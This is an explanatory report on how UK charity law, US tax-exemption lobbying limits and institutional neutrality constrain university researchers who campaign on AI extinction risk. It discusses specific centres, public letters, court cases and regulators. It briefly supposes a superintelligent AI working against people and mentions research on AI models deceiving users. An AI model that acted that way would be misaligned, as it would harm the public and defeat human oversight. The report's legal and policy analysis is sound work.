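# Charity law, lobbying limits and institutional neutrality: how far university researchers can advocate on AI risk

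## The organisations and the kinds of advocacy at issue

Researchers at several universities study whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, and some have concluded that governments should restrict it by law. Their employers cannot campaign for such laws as freely as a company or a trade union can. Most universities in the United Kingdom are charities, and private non-profit universities in the United States generally hold a similar status under section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code. A UK charity cannot have a political purpose, a 501(c)(3) organisation can lobby only within limits, and neither can support a candidate for office. Many universities have also adopted institutional neutrality, a policy of taking no official position on public controversies that do not affect their own work. People disagree about how far researchers can go under these rules and how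 far it would be wise to go.

### What the researchers fear, and why some want laws

"AI risk" in this debate means the largest possible harms, human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, not problems such as biased hiring software. Jo Jiao, a student who helped start an AI safety group at the University of Chicago, describes two kinds of risk in *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (Feder, 2026). People might misuse AI, or a superintelligent system, one that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, might itself work against people. Daniel Holz, the physicist who founded Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, told Feder that the worry is generally AI combined with something else, such as nuclear command, infrastructure or cyberattacks.

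Nobody can say with much confidence how likely any of this is. The mathematician Timothy Gowers offers a useful perspective because he came to the subject late. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that climate change had worried him more until recently, and that he remains far too uncertain to press any particular view. He nevertheless joined the scientific advisory panel of the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute because the stakes are so high. He calculates that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million, a thousandth of the world's population.

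Jacob Tsimerman founded that institute. He won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in the summer of 2026 and immediately announced that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety. Yet he readily admits, Gowers reports, that something like an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety than better theory, especially in the short term. The reasoning is that a paper showing a system is dangerous doesn't oblige any company to stop. A company that stops voluntarily may lose ground to rivals that carry on, whereas a law or treaty could bind them all. People who accept this reasoning will see publication as only part of the job, but those who think the danger is remote or expect a bad law will not.

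### Charities and 501(c)(3) organisations

A charity in UK law is a body set up only for purposes that the law counts as charitable, and for the public benefit. Advancing education is such a purpose. In *Universities*, Mary Synge (2022), a specialist in charity law, cites ample authority that universities qualify, including a House of Lords judgment that the establishment of a university is "beyond doubt a charity". Most English universities are "exempt charities". They are still subject to charity law, but they need not register with the Charity Commission, the general regulator, and the Office for Students oversees them instead. Other universities are registered charities under the Commission. Synge writes in *Most universities are charities* that this split "makes little sense".

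There is some doubt about whether all universities are charities. The statute describes the listed universities as exempt charities only "in so far as they are charities", and the former polytechnics, which became universities in 1992, began as public-sector institutions. Synge treats their status as an open question. In practice, nearly every university describes itself as a charity on its website, and its governors have to act accordingly.

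The status is worth a good deal of money. A UK charity pays no tax on most of the income it spends on its purposes, and it gets at least 80 per cent off business rates, the local tax on non-domestic property. It also reclaims the basic-rate tax on donations through a scheme called Gift Aid, so a taxpayer's gift of £100 brings in £125. In the United States, a 501(c)(3) organisation generally pays no federal income tax on the income from its charitable, educational or scientific work, though the richest universities pay a tax on their investment returns. Its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. For a donor who itemises deductions and pays tax at 24 per cent, a gift of $100 costs roughly $76, and the Treasury forgoes the rest in tax.

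These benefits come with limits. Those who run a charity may use their powers only to further its purpose, a duty Synge considers of prime importance. A university that exists to advance education and research cannot simply adopt stopping superintelligence as a new purpose, however strongly its governors feel. Charities also accept restrictions on political activity in return for these benefits.

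### The university centres

A research centre is a unit inside a university, usually with its own name, director and funders. It is not normally a separate legal entity. Its staff are the university's employees and its grants are the university's money, so lobbying by the centre counts as lobbying by the university.

The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. According to the centre's *About us*, they wanted to direct a little of Cambridge's intellectual resources and reputation towards securing humanity's long-term future. The centre lists reducing the risk of extinction as its first aim, ahead of studying it. It is now one of three centres in the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity.

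CSER is active in late 2026 and is directed by S. M. Amadae. It covers biological and environmental dangers as well as AI. Feder reports that some of its researchers have worked inside government agencies to share findings about arms control and online regulation with civil servants. Its first master's students, about 30 in all, graduated in July.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, has run since 2016 and leans towards technical work on making AI systems safe. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2026) invited about 250 researchers, practitioners and policymakers to its tenth annual workshop in June. Several people around the centre hold ordinary academic posts. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People* lists Emma Pierson, for example, as an affiliated assistant professor of computer science at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley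 — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016) records the university as the recipient of the US funder's $5,555,550 grant to support CHAI. Berkeley is a state university, so both California's rules for public bodies and federal tax law apply to it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005, at first for three years, and it helped to start the academic study of both existential risk and AI governance. Its closure shows how little independence a university centre has. According to the account FHI left on its website, the Faculty of Philosophy froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. The university's statement, quoted in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, described it as "a research centre in the Faculty of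 Philosophy". A separate charity with its own trustees could have gone on raising money despite the faculty's objections.

### The bodies outside universities

Research nonprofits do much the same work as the university centres but are independent of any university. One example is GovAI, which left Oxford in 2021 and has offices in Washington and London. It describes itself as a think tank, produces research for governments and companies, and trains more than a hundred fellows a year. It is also a 501(c)(3) organisation, so even outside a university it is subject to the limits that US tax law attaches to that status.

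An advocacy group works mainly to change laws, policies or public opinion. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* is a campaign page for a ban on developing superintelligence, with a "take action" button. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, also belongs mostly with the advocacy groups. It calls itself a think tank and publishes research, but in February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation across the United States, and it also asks visitors to its home page to take action.

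The institute has ties to universities. Its president, Max Tegmark, is a professor at MIT, and it is one of the funders of Holz's laboratory at Chicago.

In the United States, a "super PAC" is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates so long as it does not coordinate with their campaigns. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts $72.3 million of spending by AI-focused super PACs on the 2026 midterm elections up to 6 November. Committees on the technology industry's side, which want a single federal law to override state rules, spent $27.9 million. Those that favour safety rules, or that campaign against the industry on populist grounds, spent $44.4 million.

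The industry's committees "struggled to turn spending into victories" (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). Public First, a pro-regulation group, told Stan (2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*) that the results were a "crushing blow" to efforts against regulation. Voters' anger about data centres contributed a good deal to the losses, so the results are weak evidence of what the committees' money achieved.

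### Six acts

Suppose a salaried researcher at a centre such as CSER or CHAI becomes convinced that companies are building systems nobody will be able to control. During working hours, and under a university title, the researcher could do any of the following.

1. Publish a finding of danger. This is ordinary academic work. Tsimerman and Andrew Critch, for instance, wrote a paper that classifies the ways AI might kill everyone and gives example scenarios for each class. Findings shade into recommendations, however. On Oxford's own website, Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Flying blind into the AI age*, called for better tools to measure the safety of AI. A month later, on the same site, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *AI’s existential crisis*, argued that the public should demand more than promises of economic growth, which is some way from reporting a result.

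2. Answer a committee's written request for evidence. Committees of the UK Parliament regularly publish calls for written evidence that anybody may answer, while a committee of Congress is more likely to write to a chosen expert. FHI advised the British Parliament, according to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*. The researcher speaks here because legislators asked, and may well tell them what the law should be.

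3. Sign a public letter for a halt. The leading example is a statement that the Future of Life Institute launched on 22 October 2025, a date that Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*, confirms. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once most scientists agree that the work can proceed safely and under control, and once the public firmly backs it. They include Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, and Berkeley's Stuart Russell, who founded CHAI. Russell disputes the obvious description of it: "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", he says in the institute's announcement, by Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. He calls it a proposal to require adequate safety measures. It names no bill and addresses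 no legislature.

4. Ask legislators to pass a named bill. In August 2024 Bengio, Russell, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's political leaders in support of SB 1047, a state bill on the safety of the largest AI models. The legislature passed it and the governor vetoed it.

5. Urge the public to write to legislators. Advocacy groups do this as a matter of course. A researcher does it by ending a public lecture with a request that the audience write to their representatives about a bill, or by putting the same request in the centre's newsletter.

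6. Back a candidate. The researcher might endorse someone in a newspaper article signed with a university title, or use the centre's mailing list to support a candidate who promises to regulate AI.

Not all public letters call for a halt. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* traces the 2025 statement back to two letters of 2023. The center organised one, which only acknowledged that AI poses a risk of extinction, while the other, from the Future of Life Institute, called for a pause in training. On 16 September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are fellows or foreign members of the Royal Society, the UK's science academy, wrote to its president, Paul Nurse. They wanted the academy to declare the pace of AI development an "emergency", according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026), and almost 200 researchers had signed by the next day.

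The *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* states that none of its signatories has any significant involvement with AI companies. Terence Tao supported the letter but was ineligible to sign because he had collaborated with the industry. He instead gave space on his blog to Oxford's Ben Green, who argued in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (2026) that mathematicians can see the danger independently and should say so "loudly". Two months later, the Royal Society's response appeared to be a conference, and Luckhurst (2026), in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, found it unclear whether the signatories had wanted one.

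Any of the six acts looks different if the researcher does it at home and without using their university title. In *AI in mathematics 2026* (2026), a postdoctoral researcher in Madrid mentions volunteering for the campaign group PauseAI Czech "in my own time" and adds that the views are personal. Whether such a disclaimer has any legal effect depends on attribution, the question of when a person's words or acts count as their employer's.

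People hold three main views on what researchers should do. Some want universities and their centres to take no side, some want researchers to advocate from their university posts, and others would leave campaigning to separate organisations. They disagree about whose speech it is when an academic calls for a law, whether advocacy damages experts' credibility, and whether it is campaign groups or university centres that have changed policy.

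## What UK charity law allows a university to campaign for

A university in England or Wales may call for a law on AI, brief MPs about it and ask the public to support it, if this helps the university to advance education and research. It may not make changing the law its purpose, and it may not back a party or a candidate. Judges developed the ban on political purposes case by case, and the Charities Act 2011, which defines what a charity is, does not mention it.

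### The cases behind the rule

In *National Anti-Vivisection Society v IRC* (1948), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, refused to give the society a charity's exemption from income tax. The society wanted to end all experiments on live animals. *Advocating law reform or government policy change as valid charitable purposes* (Wilde, 2024) sets out the two grounds for the decision. First, the society had not proved that abolition would benefit the public, since abolition was liable to do more harm than good. Second, a main purpose of the society was to change the law, which Lord Simonds considered so plainly political that he neither expected nor needed much legal authority for saying so.

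Lord Normand said that a society for the prevention of cruelty to animals could include new laws on field sports among its aims and remain a charity, if legislation was only one of its means of improving morals. If its main purpose was to get the legislation passed, it would lose its charitable status. Wilde gives the modern example of a cancer research charity that lobbies for laws to make such research easier.

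Mr Justice Slade gave the rule its present form in *McGovern v Attorney-General* (1982). Amnesty International had set up a trust whose purposes included securing the release of prisoners of conscience and abolishing torture. Slade held that these purposes were political, because the trust could achieve them only by getting governments to change their laws or decisions. The trust's purpose of researching human rights and publishing the results would have been charitable by itself, but every purpose of a charity has to be charitable, so the whole trust failed.

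Slade reasoned that judges would often be unable to tell whether a proposed change in the law would do good. Even if they could, a judge who endorsed it would be doing Parliament's job, or the government's if the change was to policy. Endorsing reforms in other countries could cause diplomatic trouble. Slade also wanted to preserve public confidence in the courts' impartiality, and to spare the Attorney-General, who enforces charitable trusts, from enforcing controversial ones.

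### Whether the reasons are good ones

The claim that judges cannot weigh the merits of a law is hard to reconcile with the 1948 case, because the Lords weighed the merits of abolishing vivisection and found against it. Simon Gardner, a trusts lawyer whom Wilde quotes, argued that judges now have to decide whether a political purpose is beneficial, because the Charities Act makes a purpose charitable if it falls within a statutory list and benefits the public. The High Court disagreed in *Hanchett-Stamford v Attorney-General* (2008), a case about a league opposed to performing animals, and confirmed that the old rule against political purposes had survived. Wilde explains the rule as part of the public benefit requirement, which a political purpose fails because nobody can prove in court that it is beneficial.

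The worry about usurping Parliament can also be answered, because a judge can accept that public argument about a law is good for a democracy without deciding whether the law itself is good. The High Court of Australia took roughly this approach in *Aid/Watch* (2010), a case about a group that campaigned on overseas aid. New Zealand's Supreme Court gave up the blanket exclusion of political purposes in a 2014 case about Greenpeace, but English judges have not followed either court.

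For AI, Slade's point about what judges can know is stronger than the critics allow. To decide whether a ban on superintelligence would benefit the public, a judge would need to estimate the probability of catastrophe, the value of the medicines and economic growth that a ban would delay, and whether other countries would comply. Specialists disagree widely about all three. An Australian judge might avoid the question by treating the debate itself as the benefit, but an English judge would have to say that the ban's benefit was unproven.

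### Education and propaganda

Research and teaching are charitable, so a campaigner might describe a campaign as education, and English judges have several times had to decide whether a gift was educational or political. In *Re Hopkinson* (1949), a testator left money for adult education on the lines of a Labour Party memorandum, and the judge treated the gift as party propaganda presented as education. In *Re Koeppler's Will Trusts* (1986), by contrast, the Court of Appeal upheld a gift to Wilton Park, a series of conferences at which politicians, officials and academics discussed international affairs. The conferences took no party line, and the judges saw them as a genuine attempt to find out and spread the truth.

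*Southwood v Attorney-General* (2000) is the closest of these cases to AI risk. The Project on Demilitarisation wanted to educate the public about militarism and disarmament. The Court of Appeal accepted that a charity could teach people about the different ways of securing peace. But the project started from the position that demilitarisation was the way to secure it, and the judges had no means of deciding whether that was right. The court inferred the project's purpose from its background papers as well as its formal objects, so drafting the objects more carefully would not have made it charitable.

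A cause can fail to qualify as charitable even if it isn't partisan. George Bernard Shaw left money to promote a reformed English alphabet, and in *Re Shaw* (1957) the judge refused to treat "mere advertisement and propaganda" as a public benefit. The trust also provided for research, but Wilde points out that this research was only to demonstrate the new alphabet's advantages.

A researcher who weighs the evidence on AI and concludes firmly that governments should halt development is still doing research. A centre runs into trouble when it starts with that conclusion and looks only for material that supports it. One test is whether the centre would publish a finding that the danger was smaller than its staff had believed.

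### The Charity Commission's guidance

The Charity Commission's *Campaigning and political activity guidance for charities* (CC9) turns the case law into practical rules. It is the fullest official account of the law, which also applies to exempt universities.

In CC9, "campaigning" covers raising awareness, changing public attitudes and pressing for compliance with existing laws. "Political activity" means trying to secure or oppose a change in the law, or in the policy or decisions of a public body, in the UK or abroad. The Commission counts the United Nations and the European Union as public bodies, so a call for an international treaty to slow AI is political activity. So is an attempt to change the testing policy of the UK's AI Security Institute, which is part of the government. Calling on regulators to enforce the duties that the EU's AI Act already places on developers is campaigning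 but not political activity.

A charity may do any amount of campaigning to further its purposes. Political activity may only support those purposes, and it must not become the charity's "continuing and sole activity". The Charity Commission lets a charity put all its resources into political activity for a time. For example, an old village preservation charity may spend everything it has on fighting a large development, without knowing how long the fight will last, if its trustees regularly review the decision. A campaign with no realistic end date is riskier because it can start to look like the charity's purpose.

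Bond, a network of international development organisations, objects to this implied time limit. Bond's *How to create an enabling environment for civil society in the UK* (2026) points out that changing a law can take decades, and proposes that a charity should be free to do nothing but campaign for as long as its purpose requires. Some of the people Bond consulted disagreed, fearing that reopening the subject would lead to tighter rules.

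A university is unlikely to approach this limit, because the charity is the whole university. A centre of thirty people could lobby all year without making lobbying the university's sole activity. The requirement that political activity support the charity's purposes is a much more serious constraint.

In one of CC9's examples, a charity for establishing young people in life bought newspaper space to publicise a protest against a war. The Commission decided that the trustees had acted in breach of trust, because the protest had too little to do with the charity's purpose. A university that campaigned for a ban on superintelligence could reply that there will be no education if everybody is dead. That is true, but the argument is too broad, because it would also justify a university campaigning on nuclear weapons, pandemics or any war that might spread, and the youth charity could have made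 the same argument.

A law that gave independent researchers access to powerful models, or made companies publish their safety tests, would have a much closer connection with a university's work than a ban, because it would directly help research. A university's best argument for campaigning for a ban is probably that its own researchers have studied the danger, and that explaining what their findings mean for legislation is part of making the research useful. No court has ruled on such a case, but a judge might well accept a policy paper and a briefing for MPs on this basis and reject a billboard campaign.

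A university's trustees, who are the members of its council or governing body, decide whether it campaigns. They need reasonable grounds for thinking that a campaign will be effective and worth its cost, and they have to consider the university's reputation. They also must not let the campaign be used to promote a staff member's personal political views.

The Commission lets charities use emotive and controversial material as long as it is accurate and has a well-founded evidence base. For example, it accepted an animal welfare charity's emotive advertisements for a ban on hunting with dogs. A centre can therefore say that many researchers take the risk of extinction from AI seriously, and it can show alarming test results. A poster that presented one researcher's guess at the probability of extinction as an established figure would be hard to defend.

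CC9 permits a charity to support a party's policy but never the party or its candidates, since a party also has policies on other matters, such as tax and defence. A charity that talks to parties should stay neutral between them and be open about its contacts. The Charity Commission's *Charities and campaigning* (2026), published before the Welsh and local elections that May, adds that charities must not even "be seen to" promote or criticise a party or candidate. The Commission also promised to support charities' right to campaign and to resist complaints that "weaponise" their legitimate work.

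Pressure on private companies is not political activity. The Commission's examples are shareholder action and a campaign to get a multinational to sell fair-trade products. This matters for AI because a few companies make many of the decisions that worry researchers. A university centre could publicly ask OpenAI or Google DeepMind to delay a model, publish its test results or admit outside examiners, and the limit on continuing political activity would not apply. The campaign would still have to further the university's purposes at a reasonable cost. It would become political activity if the centre asked ministers to compel the companies, or asked the companies to support a bill.

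### Law reform as a charitable purpose

Wilde argues that the textbooks state the rule against political purposes too broadly. In Wilde's view, a body can be a charity even if it exists to propose changes in the law, so long as it starts from a politically neutral position and its proposals are informed by expert analysis, research or consultation. The idea goes back to L. A. Sheridan, who suggested in 1973 that law reform could be charitable if its methods were those "of the academy and not that of the hustings". Sheridan observed that universities do a great deal of work on law reform and would have to stop if it were not charitable.

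Wilde cites in support a 1972 decision in which the Court of Appeal held that the Incorporated Council of Law Reporting, a non-profit company that publishes judgments, was a charity, partly because it helped the administration and development of the law. Judges develop the law through precedent, sometimes by overturning old rules, and Lord Justice Sachs expressly included the "betterment" of the law among the benefits to the community. Wilde reasons that if it is charitable to help judges improve the law, it should also be charitable to help legislators improve it through neutral and well-researched proposals. Since the courts treat government policy like law, policy proposals should qualify too.

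The argument deals with Slade's main objections. Wilde imagines wealthy parents who have lost a child to drugs and who endow an institute to study drugs law, publish its findings and advocate the changes it concludes are desirable. No reform has been proposed when the institute is founded, so a judge only has to decide whether expert study of the law benefits the public. It plainly does, and the judge can say so without endorsing any reform or intruding on Parliament's work. Wilde would not extend this to a trust that lobbies for a finished proposal, even one from the Law Commission, the state body that recommends reforms. Such a trust adds no new analysis and resembles Shaw's alphabet trust.

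An institute on AI law could fit this description, but its founders would have to leave open whether the right answer was a ban, a licensing system or no new law. Hiring equal numbers of enthusiasts and opponents would not make it neutral, because Wilde requires a neutral starting point rather than a balance of partisan papers.

The argument is weakest once the institute has reached its conclusion. Its staff might spend the next ten years doing little except lobbying for the ban they recommended in its second year, and by then they would look very like the lobbyists for a finished proposal. Wilde's test concerns what a body is established to do, so it gives little help with one that changes later. The 1972 case also differs from this one, because a publisher of law reports does not urge judges to decide cases differently. Wilde acknowledges that partisan think tanks might feign neutrality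 to obtain charitable status, but expects the regulator and their political enemies to catch them. The argument is a scholar's reading of the cases, and no court has adopted it. Universities need it less than independent institutes do, because research and the publication of its results are already charitable as education.

### Two centres compared

Suppose one group of academics founds a centre to study whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and what would reduce the risk. After four years, most of its staff conclude that governments should ban superintelligence. Another group founds a centre to obtain that ban and hires researchers to argue for it.

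If these were independent bodies, the Commission would probably register only the centre for study. In a close parallel from CC9, an organisation that exists to oppose a new runway has a political purpose, while one that protects the environment can be a charity even if it campaigns against the government's airports policy among other things. The Commission would also refuse to register a body that aims to prevent all abortions, because only a change in the law could achieve this. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would also need law, but better engineering, voluntary restraint by companies and public understanding could all help reduce the risk from AI without it. CSER's first aim, reducing the risk of extinction, is therefore compatible with charity law.

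Inside a university, neither centre has a separate legal status to lose, so the test is whether the governors are using the university's money for the university's purposes. If a donor offered £5 million "to secure a ban on superintelligence", the governors could not properly accept it on those terms. They could ask the donor to fund research into whether a ban would work, but after *Southwood* rewording the gift would not be enough if the plans and job advertisements were still written on the assumption that it would.

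The centre for study may argue for the ban its staff have come to favour. Its governors would be wise to record why this serves the university's purposes and to set a date for reviewing the decision. They would also want the centre to keep testing the case against a ban. Money that a donor gave only for research must still be spent on research, even if the staff now think something else is more urgent.

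### The six acts

The following assumes that the researcher acts for the university, so that the act counts as the university's own.

1. Publishing a finding of danger is research, and charity law does not restrict it. A recommendation at the end does not change this if it follows from the work. A separate paper that the centre writes to persuade ministers is political activity, though of a kind that is easy to justify.

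2. Answering a committee's request for evidence is lawful even if the answer recommends legislation. CC9 lets a charity comment on proposed laws and supply MPs and peers with information for debates. A university with relevant expertise will have little difficulty in connecting this with its purposes.

3. Signing a letter for a halt is political activity if the halt requires a law, as the 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence does. It makes no difference that the letter names no bill. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter was a mixture, because it asked laboratories to pause and asked governments to step in if they did not. A university may sign such a letter if its governors can explain the connection with education and research. If it joins a continuing coalition, it must also make sure that its money goes only on its own purposes.

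4. Asking legislators to pass a named bill is lawful on the same condition. CC9 expressly allows a charity to support or oppose a bill in Parliament, and even to promote new legislation. The same principles apply to a bill in California.

5. Urging the public to write to their MPs is also lawful. The Commission lets charities supply the public with material to send, and organise petitions and demonstrations. The governors must be able to show that they considered the decision properly. A university would find this harder to justify than evidence to a committee, because a mass mailing relies less on its expertise and may do more damage to its reputation.

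6. Backing a candidate is unlawful, however good the candidate's policy on AI. CC9 gives the example of a charity's chief executive who signs a newspaper letter in that capacity in support of a candidate. Lending a candidate the centre's mailing list would be support in kind. The university may still praise the policy, and it may invite all the candidates to debate it.

### Who enforces the rules

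The Office for Students (OfS) is the "principal regulator" of the exempt universities and must do what it reasonably can to promote their compliance with charity law. Synge, in *Regulation of universities as charities*, argues that the term "principal regulator" is misleading. The Charity Commission's main tool is the statutory inquiry, which can lead to the removal of a trustee or the appointment of an interim manager. The OfS cannot open such an inquiry, and the Commission cannot open one into an exempt charity unless the OfS requests it.

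The Commission can still use some powers without a request, after consulting the OfS. It can demand documents, issue an official warning, direct how a charity uses its property or disqualify someone from serving as a trustee. The OfS has strong powers of its own, including fines and deregistration, but it holds them as the regulator of higher education. Synge thinks the Commission is unlikely to act on its own initiative, since the information goes to the OfS.

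Synge found that the OfS had also reduced that information. Its predecessor, the Higher Education Funding Council for England, made exempt universities publish a web page about their trustees and constitution and report serious incidents much as registered charities do. The OfS dropped both requirements after it took over in 2018, and offered universities an optional mailing list for updates on charity law. Synge concluded that the OfS "barely merits the title of 'information-gatherer'", and would prefer to put all universities under the Commission. The OfS has kept its guidance for exempt charities, *Regulatory advice 5* (2018), largely as it was. The latest update, in March 2024, explained how universities could sign up for email alerts.

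The University of Cambridge is an exempt charity, but its colleges are registered with the Charity Commission, as are the Oxford and Durham colleges, the Welsh universities and the University of Buckingham. Two academics working on the same campaign, one through a Cambridge centre and the other through a Cambridge college, could therefore face scrutiny from different regulators.

There appears to be no reported case of a regulator or court acting against an English university for political campaigning. The two investigations Synge discusses, at Bath in 2017 and De Montfort in 2019, were about governance. The funding council began the Bath investigation after a whistleblower's disclosure and did not ask the Charity Commission for an inquiry.

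The nearest precedents concern students' unions, which are often educational charities themselves. In *Baldry v Feintuck* (1972), a judge stopped the students' union at Sussex from spending money on a campaign against the end of free school milk. In *Webb v O'Doherty* (1991), another judge stopped a union from funding a campaign against the Gulf War, but accepted that students could discuss political questions as part of their education. Both campaigns had little to do with what the students were studying. A research centre's call for a law on its own subject would be easier to defend, but the cases show that a court can intervene even when a regulator does not.

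Serious penalties for charities are rare. In the year to March 2026 the Commission concluded 4,996 cases on all subjects and opened only 69 statutory inquiries, according to Civil Society's *Commission vows to improve response rates as caseloads rise* (2026). It usually responds to improper campaigning with advice. But trustees who deliberately misuse substantial funds for politics may have to repay them, so weak oversight does not make improper campaigning safe for a university's governors.

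### Scotland

The Office of the Scottish Charity Regulator regulates Scottish universities under the Charities and Trustee Investment (Scotland) Act 2005. Scotland has no class of exempt charities, so its universities are on the public register. Under the Act, a body that has the purpose of advancing a political party cannot be a charity. The Act has no similar exclusion for bodies that seek to change the law, so their position is less certain than in England. Either way, a Scottish university may campaign in support of its purposes. The difference also matters less because UK tax law uses the English definition of a charitable purpose throughout the UK. A Scottish body founded to obtain a ban on superintelligence might satisfy the Scottish regulator and still fail to qualify for tax relief.

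### Election periods

Electoral law also restricts campaigning before elections. The Lobbying Act 2014 tightened the rules for "non-party campaigners", organisations that spend money on influencing elections without standing in them. The regulated period is the year before a general election and the four months before an election to a devolved parliament. An organisation whose spending on regulated activity in that period exceeds a threshold has to register with the Electoral Commission. The threshold was £10,000 across the UK at the 2024 general election.

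Bond explains that spending counts if the activity is public and people could reasonably regard it as encouraging votes for or against a party or a group of candidates, including candidates who hold a particular view on a policy. The organisation's intention does not matter. An ordinary lecture on AI risk would not count. A centre that paid for advertisements listing which candidates supported a ban could easily reach the threshold, and would probably also break charity law.

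Bond proposes exempting registered charities, which already have to keep out of party politics, because the two sets of rules are confusing and discourage them from speaking. An exemption worded that way would not cover most English universities, which are exempt charities rather than registered ones. The alternative is a test of actual intention, which Lord Hodgson recommended in a 2016 review for the government and which would also cover universities.

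The Representation of the People Bill would change other parts of the system. Picton and Hawley (2026) report in *Loose ends* that in late November the House of Lords was about to begin detailed scrutiny of the Bill's political finance provisions, after the government had tabled almost 300 amendments. The Bill would require those who receive political donations above £11,180 to assess the risk that the money was foreign or illicit, according to the UK government's *Political finance* (2026). It also revises the rules on imprints, the labels that show who is behind campaign material. At present, campaigners who spend below a certain threshold don't need to put an imprint on unpaid digital material, according to the UK government's *Imprints* (2026). These changes would matter to a university only if it campaigned in elections.

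A separate proposal could affect universities all year round. In October 2026 the Ethics and Integrity Commission, reviewing lobbying at the government's request, recommended a public register of all organisations that lobby the government, including charities. Civil Society's *Lobbying register proposals could have ‘chilling effect’, charities warn* (2026) reports that registered organisations might have to pay a fee, with little or no charge for small charities. A research centre that regularly met ministers about AI would presumably have to be registered through its university.

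### Conditions on government grants

Government funding comes with its own conditions. In 2016 the Cabinet Office planned to stop recipients from spending grants on "activity intended to influence or attempt to influence Parliament, government or political parties" (quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *Cabinet Office issues guidance on 'anti-lobbying' clause and grant agreements*). Read literally, this could have stopped scientists from using research grants to tell ministers about their results. After months of criticism, the science minister, Jo Johnson, said that the government did not intend the clause to cover the research councils or the national academies, according to Times Higher Education's *Anti-lobbying clause* (2016). The government paused the clause that April and replaced it with new grant standards in December. Costigan notes in *Anti Lobbying Clause* that these standards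 did not cover formula funding, the block grants for research that universities receive without applying for particular projects.

The current version, the UK government's *Guidance for General Grants Minimum Requirement Six* (2025), allows research grants to pay for publishing and publicising results, sharing information with Parliament and giving expert advice on policy. Grants may also cover evidence to select committees and answers to public consultations where these are relevant to the work. They may not pay for lobbying, meaning attempts to influence Parliament, the government or legislation, unless it is directly relevant to the outcomes in the grant agreement. Recipients also may not normally use the money to get other people to respond to a consultation.

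Suppose a centre has a government grant to test whether AI models deceive their users. The grant could pay for a paper and a briefing to MPs about the results. If the centre's director spent a month urging MPs to ban superintelligence, the university should pay for that month from other funds. The UK government tells recipients that they may generally use money from elsewhere as they see fit, "except where the activity could cause reputational damage to the Government". A centre that publicly attacked ministers' AI policy might worry about this exception, even if it used a private donor's money.

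## What US tax law allows a university to lobby for

A private university in the United States may ask Congress to pass a law on AI or any other subject, as long as lobbying is not a substantial part of what the university does. A large university does so much else that one research centre could lobby all year without approaching this default limit. Some universities have instead chosen a dollar limit, which a single well-funded centre could exceed. No 501(c)(3) organisation may back a candidate.

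"Lobbying" here means trying to influence legislation, so it is narrower than "political activity" in UK charity law. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, enforces the limits.

### How Congress came to limit the amount

In 1919 the Treasury barred charities from spreading "controversial or partisan propaganda", reasoning that it was not educational. *Law Clinics and Lobbying Restrictions* (2013), by the law professors Barry and Karin, traces how a court and then Congress replaced that rule. They examine whether clinics can lobby when their law students work for real clients, and much of their answer applies equally to a research centre.

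*Slee v Commissioner* (1930) concerned a donor who wanted to deduct gifts to the American Birth Control League, which did medical work and campaigned to repeal the laws against contraception. Judge Learned Hand, writing for a federal appeals court, asked whether the campaign served the league's charitable purpose, not whether it was controversial. He gave the example of a state university, which remains an educational institution though it constantly asks the legislature for money, and would remain one even if it asked, in Tennessee, for permission to teach evolution. The court refused the deduction because the league wanted repeal in general, not merely the removal of legal obstacles to its own medical work. Hand wrote that "the Treasury stands aside" in controversies of that sort.

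Congress largely adopted this position in the Revenue Act of 1934, but it restricted the amount of lobbying, whereas Hand's test had concerned its purpose. In words that remain in section 501(c)(3), "no substantial part" of a charity's activities may consist of attempts to influence legislation. A charity that lobbies heavily can therefore lose its status even if all of its lobbying serves its charitable purpose. The senators had meant to stop people deducting "selfish" gifts that advanced the donor's own interests. David Reed, the senator behind the amendment, admitted that it went much further than the committee had intended.

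Barry and Karin conclude that academic freedom does not exempt a university from the limit. Since 1934, a good educational reason for lobbying has been irrelevant, even when a professor lobbies with students purely to teach them how laws are made. The Supreme Court upheld the limit in *Regan v Taxation with Representation* (1983), ruling that the First Amendment does not require Congress to subsidise lobbying. Those who want to lobby without limit can set up a 501(c)(4) organisation, whose donors get no tax deduction.

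### The substantial part test

The substantial part test applies to every 501(c)(3) organisation that has not chosen the alternative. Nobody has defined "substantial". The IRS looks at all the facts of the case, including the money an organisation spends on lobbying and the time its staff and volunteers give to it. Barry and Karin add the publicity an organisation gives to its lobbying and whether the lobbying is continuous or occasional.

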